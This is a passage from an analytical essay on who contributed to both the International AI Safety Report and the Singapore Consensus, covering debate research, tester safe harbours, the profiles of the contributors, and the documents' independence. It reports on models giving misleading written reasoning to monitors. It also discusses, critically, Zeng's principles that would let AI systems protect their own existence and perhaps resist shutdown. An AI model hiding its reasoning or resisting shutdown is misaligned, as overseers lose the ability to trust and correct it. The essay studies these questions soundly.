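Later experiments used language models as debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues again hid the story from the judges. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy after reading debates, compared with 60 per cent without any arguments, and weaker language models acting as judges rose from 48 to 76 per cent. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Debate generally beat consultancy.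 It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but results on other tasks were mixed. The evidence for debate is therefore strongest when the debaters have information the judge lacks, as in the study by Michael's team, and weaker when their advantage is ability.

The Consensus acknowledges that debate might not work for superhuman systems. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues also warned that developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, although nobody has verified that the supervising systems are trustworthy. They added that better oversight methods can help companies build systems too capable for people to monitor reliably, so work on these methods isn't automatically good for safety.

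The drafters make more use of another paper that Michael co-wrote, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models often picked "A" even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. The Consensus cites this as evidence that a model's written reasoning can mislead the people monitoring it. The result is also a problem for debate, because a judge can rely only on the debaters' stated arguments.

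### Shayne Longpre and protection for independent testers

Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studies the data that developers use to train AI and the rules that govern access to it. He isn't on either 2026 contributor list. The Consensus cites his work on a problem in AI testing. People looking for dangerous behaviour in a chatbot have to ask it for dangerous things, which makes them look like criminals to the company that runs it.

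In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and his co-authors argued that companies' terms of service discourage useful research. The terms often forbid the requests that testers need to make, so testers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but they choose who may examine their products. The paper proposes that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, they wouldn't take legal action against people who test in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, they wouldn't suspend those people's accounts for testing.

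One objection is that criminals would also claim to be researchers. Longpre and his co-authors suggested that companies let independent bodies such as universities vet testers in advance, or at least explain suspensions and hear appeals. Vetting would make abuse harder, but it would favour people with university connections over the independent testers who most need protection.

Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the paper, also belonged to the Report's writing group. The Consensus leaves out legal protection for testers. Song and colleagues cite the paper only to warn that companies may obstruct useful testing when they monitor users for misuse. They ask for monitoring methods with few false alarms.

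False alarms are such a problem because few users are dangerous. If a service has a million users and 100 of them intend serious harm, a monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent users will flag about 10,000 of them. Even if it also catches all 100 dangerous users, about 99 per cent of the people it flags will be innocent. Testers are especially likely to be wrongly flagged because they deliberately imitate dangerous users. More accurate software can reduce the other false alarms, but it can't reliably identify a tester's intentions from the words of a request. To do that, a company needs to know who the testers are, which requires the arrangements that the Consensus left out.

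In the 2026 Consensus, Bengio and colleagues repeat the warning about testers and extend the aims of user monitoring to finding people whom a chatbot might harm psychologically. The problem may grow as a result, because a researcher who poses as a suicidal user to check a chatbot's replies could now set off an alarm too.

### Dawn Song, Ya-Qin Zhang and the *Science* article

Song is a professor at Berkeley who works on computer security and machine learning. She joined the steering committee of the 2026 Consensus, which lists her first only because it orders committee members alphabetically by first name. The 2026 Report does not list her.

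*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018) describes one of Song's best-known experiments. Kevin Eykholt, Song and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. People could still read it easily, but an image-recognition system mistook it for a different sign in 84.8 per cent of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. The Consensus doesn't cite this study, but it discusses the same weakness in newer systems at length, including specially worded requests that make chatbots ignore their safety training.

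Song co-wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), which held that scientific understanding of AI's risks was still limited and called for more research and more openness from companies. Casper's *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* warns of the dangers of waiting for proof. The two positions differ in emphasis but are compatible if governments demand information from companies before there is proof of harm. Song and Casper both had leading roles in the Consensus.

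Zhang is an engineer whose early research was on digital video. He ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and was president of the Chinese technology company Baidu before he moved to Tsinghua University, where he founded an institute for applied AI research. He was a senior adviser to the 2026 Report and served on the steering committee of the 2026 Consensus.

He has supported firm limits on AI. He, Bengio, Russell and the computer scientist Andrew Yao convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. Zhang and Song both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk that the Consensus quotes.

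Their most direct link to the Consensus is *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, the May 2024 article in *Science* that the drafters name among their sources. Its 25 authors included Mindermann and six of the eight members of the planning committee: Bengio, Russell, Song, Zhang, Xue Lan and Tegan Maharaj. The drafters were therefore drawing largely on their own committee's published views when they used the article.

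The article argued that companies were moving towards AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and that society was badly prepared for rapid progress. Its authors feared large-scale misuse and an irreversible loss of human control. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety, and asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. The research they wanted included better oversight of advanced systems, ways to see how models work internally, and tests for dangerous abilities, all of which are in the Consensus.

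The other half of the article called for well-funded regulators that could act quickly, and for requiring developers of the most advanced systems to prove that their plans were safe. Recommending what governments should do was outside the scope of both the Report and the Consensus, so readers who know only those two documents could easily miss how much regulation several of their leading contributors supported.

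By 2026 some of this had returned. Bengio and colleagues still treat policy research as outside the scope of the Consensus, but they write in their conclusion that technical solutions will be far from sufficient without robust policies. They point out that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to reduce the risk, but that market incentives alone had not been enough to make companies act. They ask policymakers to require more openness from the leading developers, partly because safety researchers need the information.

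## Government nominees, policy staff and the make-up of the group

The other five members of the shared group became involved in the two documents through government, policy work or administration. They are the panel nominees Yi Zeng and Denise Wong, the writer Kwan Yee Ng, and Benjamin Prud'homme and Freya Hempleman of the secretariat. Zeng is also a researcher, and the Consensus cites his work.

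### What a nominee could decide

Bengio chose the Report's writers, but each government chose its own panel member. The nominees also had some say over the procedures, which the UK government (2025) describes as agreed between the chair and the panel.

Once drafting began, nominees could object to the text but couldn't veto any of it. If a nominee thought a sentence exaggerated the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, the UK government's procedures required Bengio and the secretariat to look for wording that every member could accept. If they found none, the nominee could have the disagreement recorded but couldn't keep the sentence out, even if most of the panel agreed with the objection.

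The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a much stronger advisory council for the United Nations' panel on AI, one that could change the wording of a report by a two-thirds vote on each amendment. The council would also have to approve the final text, by the same majority if it couldn't reach consensus. If it had 33 members, like the Report's panel, 22 could rewrite a sentence and 12 could block the whole document.

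The Oxford proposal was meant to win political support, but a large enough group could use it to weaken a finding for political reasons. The UK rules prevent this, although they also make it easier for a government to disown a text that its nominee never approved. Bengio and colleagues made the limits of the role more explicit in the 2026 Report, writing that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and did not endorse any policy.

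### Yi Zeng and life with autonomous AI

Zeng studies brain-inspired AI and AI ethics and safety at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In April 2025 he was also on China's national committee for AI governance and advised the UN, UNESCO and the World Health Organization, according to the Singapore Conference on AI. In November 2025, when he gave the lecture described in Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025), he was still at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

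Zeng is also one of the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which was launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The association is a network of existing institutions, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that it had no staff or budget of its own. Its relationship with the government was unclear, although an official at China's main economic planning agency had confirmed its government backing. Zeng therefore had close ties to the state, but his views are not a reliable guide to government policy.

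The Consensus cites two of his works in its section on society's resilience. That section raises the question of how institutions and norms could adapt if AI systems come to act as autonomous entities, and perhaps to be recognised as such.

In the older work, *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, Zeng, Lu and Sun (2023) propose principles for a society that people share with AI systems at least as intelligent as humans. The principles treat these systems as a form of life. Eleven apply to the AI systems, six to people and five to both. The AI systems should develop empathy, obey the law and protect people's privacy. People should adapt their laws to the new society, and should not do to other forms of life what they would not want done to themselves.

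Some of these principles conflict with research that the Consensus recommends. Zeng and his co-authors want people to respect an advanced AI system's privacy unless it poses an actual challenge to human safety, but much control research involves monitoring systems before anything goes wrong. They also want such systems to protect their own existence, as long as this endangers nobody and no legal ruling has gone against them. If a company wanted to switch off a harmless system because it cost too much to run, researchers who work on making AI accept shutdown would want the system to comply, but this principle might entitle it to resist. Song and colleagues cite the principles only as work on how society might adapt, which doesn't commit them to Zeng's answers.

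The second work, *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, appears in the Consensus under an earlier title, *Redefining Superalignment*. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that making very advanced AI follow human values will not be enough. They want people and AI to shape their values together, with both changing over time. They object that methods such as assistance games and debate, which Russell and Michael have studied, depend entirely on human feedback and fixed guidelines. They think this makes it hard for an advanced system to adopt values as its own.

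Their alternative combines two kinds of safeguard. Automated tools would look for differences between a system's values and people's, then explain and correct them, with people making the final decisions. The system would also have a sense of self and the ability to empathise, so that it would care about people without being told to. Zeng and colleagues want both safeguards because they admit that a system that understands other minds well could use that ability to deceive people.

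A difficulty with this plan is that it is harder to tell when an AI system has gone wrong if human values are also supposed to change. For example, a system might gradually persuade its users to care less about their privacy. It would then appear well aligned because its users agreed with it. Leaving the final decision to people would not help much, because the system would already have influenced their judgement.

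Another researcher called Yi Zeng appears in the reference list as a co-author of a 2023 paper showing that further training can weaken a language model's safety even when nobody intends it to.

### Denise Wong and the host agency

Wong is an assistant chief executive at IMDA, the agency that organised the conference, and a deputy commissioner of Singapore's data protection regulator. Before that she led work on legislation against online harms and set up an office to regulate social media platforms, according to the Singapore Conference on AI. By May 2026 she was also co-director of the Singapore AI Safety Institute and co-chair of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Denise Wong* (2026).

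Wong's agency supplied two of the Consensus's five writing coordinators, so it had a much more direct role in the Consensus than she had in the Report. The UK government hosted most of the Report's secretariat, but nobody in the Report's writing group was listed at a government department or agency.

The agency may have influenced the introduction to the Consensus, where Song and colleagues argue that a trusted environment helps people embrace AI and gives "maximal space for innovation". IMDA officials make a similar argument in *Strengthening global AI Safety*. But scientists could easily have written the same thing, and the technical sections contain no obviously Singaporean position.

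### Ng, Prud'homme and Hempleman

Ng works at Concordia AI, a social enterprise based in Beijing. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, she manages Concordia AI's engagement with the UN, the AI safety summits and "Track II" dialogues, in which experts from different countries unofficially discuss matters their governments may find difficult. She also publishes research on AI safety in China. Of the three members of the shared group who worked in China, only she helped to write the Report.

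Prud'homme is a lawyer who advised Canada's foreign minister on human rights and multilateral relations before joining Mila, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Benjamin Prud'homme* (2025). Hempleman was the secretariat's international lead.

The secretariat's staff advised Bengio on whom to recruit as writers and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. They also collated the panel's comments and coordinated the edits that followed. With 33 nominees commenting on a long report, the people who organise the comments can affect which ones get attention. The published lists don't show what, if anything, Prud'homme or Hempleman changed.

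Credit for this work is also inconsistent. The Report leaves the secretariat out of its count of 96 experts, but Mila's Benjamin Prud'homme lists both the Report and the Consensus among his publications.

### Where the fourteen worked

The Report lists five of the fourteen at institutions in the United States, three in Canada, three in China, two in the United Kingdom and one in Singapore. Half were at Mila (three), Berkeley (two) or MIT (two). None worked in the European Union, Japan, India, Africa or Latin America. These figures are based on employers, not nationality.

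The group is so concentrated partly because only two of the Report's 33 nominees (6 per cent) contributed to the Consensus, compared with four of its 28 writers (14 per cent) and four of its 32 senior advisers (about 13 per cent). The nominees gave the Report much of its geographical range. *International AI Safety Report* lists nominees from Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Rwanda, among other countries, but none of the nominees from these seven contributed to the Consensus.

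Some governments and international bodies sent other people to Singapore. The contributors included staff from the Japanese, Korean and British AI safety institutes, the EU's AI Office and the OECD. But the 2025 Consensus lists no contributors from institutions in India or Africa, and its only Latin American affiliation is a French research institute's branch in Chile.

Southeast Asia was also thinly represented outside Singapore. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, the IMDA officials argue that AI research should take the region's needs into account. They describe a separate exercise in which experts from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and other countries tested AI models for regional languages and values. No institution from those four countries appears in the 2025 Consensus's list of contributors. A chatbot's safety training might work well in English and fail in Thai, and researchers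 who work mainly in English could easily give that problem too little priority.

### Are the two documents independent?

Some of the same people led both the Report and the Consensus. This raises the objection that agreement between the two documents partly reflects the same people's views, and so should add less to readers' confidence than agreement between separate groups would.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a research topic deserves priority, and that expert groups endorse 80 per cent of deserving topics and 40 per cent of undeserving ones. One endorsement doubles the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, or about 67 per cent. A second, independent endorsement doubles them again to 4:1, or 80 per cent.

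If the second group always copies the first, its endorsement adds nothing and the probability stays at 67 per cent. Now suppose it copies half the time and judges for itself the other half. After the first group has endorsed a topic, the second will endorse it 90 per cent of the time if it is deserving and 70 per cent if it isn't. The odds become

2 × (0.9 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 2.6,

or a probability of about 72 per cent. Partial copying therefore removes more than half of the benefit of a second opinion, even though the second group often thinks for itself.

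The Singapore Consensus falls somewhere between a copy of the Report and an independent judgement. Its drafters say openly that it builds on the Report, so attentive readers won't mistake it for an independent review, but this openness doesn't make the agreement between the two documents any stronger as evidence. Where the drafters adopted the Report's subject, structure or wording, the two documents should count as one source.

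The wider participation is better evidence, since about 100 people listed in the Consensus had no listed role in the Report, and 84 of the Report's 96 experts had none in the Consensus. Two of the Consensus's contributors worked at OpenAI, which was not among the companies that reviewed the 2025 Report. Their participation adds a little evidence that people at a leading developer accepted the research agenda, although they took part as individuals.

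Counting shared names, however, understates the connection between the documents. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, RAND, SaferAI and The Future Society all reviewed the Report and had staff among the Consensus's contributors. Shared employers matter less than shared authors, since colleagues often disagree, but these organisations were already part of the discussion.

The rounds of comment also provide some independent support. Song and colleagues describe several rounds, in writing and in person, which gave participants a chance to challenge claims they thought were wrong. Comments are less useful for finding omissions, because people tend to respond to what is written.

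A contributor's silence is also hard to interpret. The Report's nominees had a formal way to record disagreement, but the drafters' account of the Singapore process doesn't mention a vote or any way to register dissent. A participant who disliked one recommendation among dozens might reasonably have let it pass. The process is therefore good evidence that a varied group found the agenda as a whole acceptable, but weaker evidence that they all supported any particular item.

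Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticises the UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, and recommends that it publish each member's financial interests individually. The article mentions several existing models, including the European Medicines Agency's searchable database of disclosures and an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change committee that reviews disclosures confidentially.

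The same test is useful for the Report and the Consensus, although the article is not about them. The UK's procedures called for openness about contributors' interests. The Report's list gives employers and notes that two senior advisers contributed before they took company jobs, one of them at Meta. Knowing the employer helps, but readers still can't tell whether a professor owns shares in an AI company or advises one for a fee.

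### Who returned in 2026

The 2026 Report went through more stages of review than the first edition. Outside specialists read early drafts, and the panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then commented on a combined version. The 2026 Consensus came out of a second Singapore conference in May and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It describes itself as a complement to the Report that concentrates on the research agenda. A companion report on managing AI agents sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

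Eight of the twelve experts in the shared group contributed to the 2026 Consensus. Seven of these eight also contributed to the 2026 Report, and so worked on all four documents.

| Name | 2026 Report | 2026 Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Steering committee |
| Sören Mindermann | Scientific adviser to the chair | Lead writer |
| Stephen Casper | Writing group | Lead writer |
| Stuart Russell | Senior adviser | Steering committee |
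| Ya-Qin Zhang | Senior adviser | Steering committee |
| Kwan Yee Ng | Writing group | Writing coordinator; secretariat |
| Denise Wong | Expert Advisory Panel (Singapore) | Contributor |
| Dawn Song | – | Steering committee |
| Yi Zeng | Expert Advisory Panel (China) | – |
| Benjamin Prud'homme | Secretariat | – |
| Freya Hempleman | Secretariat | – |
| David Dalrymple | – | – |
| Shayne Longpre | – | – |
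| Julian Michael | – | – |

The panel members' names come from the author list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-five of the original 33 nominees returned, including Wong and Zeng.

Five people worked on both the Report and the Consensus for the first time in 2026. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who had also advised on the 2025 Report, joined the steering committee of the Consensus. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 Report, contributed to the Consensus, as did Ben Bucknall and Malcolm Murray, who had each led a chapter of the Report. The fifth was Jonathan Barry of Mila, a member of the Report's secretariat. With the seven who returned, twelve people were on both 2026 lists, compared with fourteen the year before.

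The Consensus drew less of its leadership from the Report in 2026. In 2025, four of the eight planning committee members had worked on that year's Report, while four of the 14 steering committee members in 2026 had worked on the new one. The share of writing coordinators who had worked on the Report changed less, from two of five in 2025 to three of seven in 2026. Two of those three were lead writers, so the people best placed to shape the text were still largely the same.

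Chinese participation in the Consensus grew even though Zeng was no longer listed. Three other leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, were on the 2026 steering committee. Concordia AI, which had two individual contributors in 2025, now had a steering committee member, a lead writer and two secretariat staff, including Ng. The contributors also included people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, none of which had appeared in the 2025 list. Their participation gives the 2026 agenda support that the first edition lacked from Chinese companies, which develop some of the most capable openly available models.

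In July 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* still listed an official from the US Department of Commerce on its advisory panel. By February 2026, the United States was no longer among the nominating countries, whose number had fallen from 30 to 29. Researchers at American universities continued to write and advise, but the draft no longer went to a nominee of the US government, which has the most direct authority over many of the leading AI companies.
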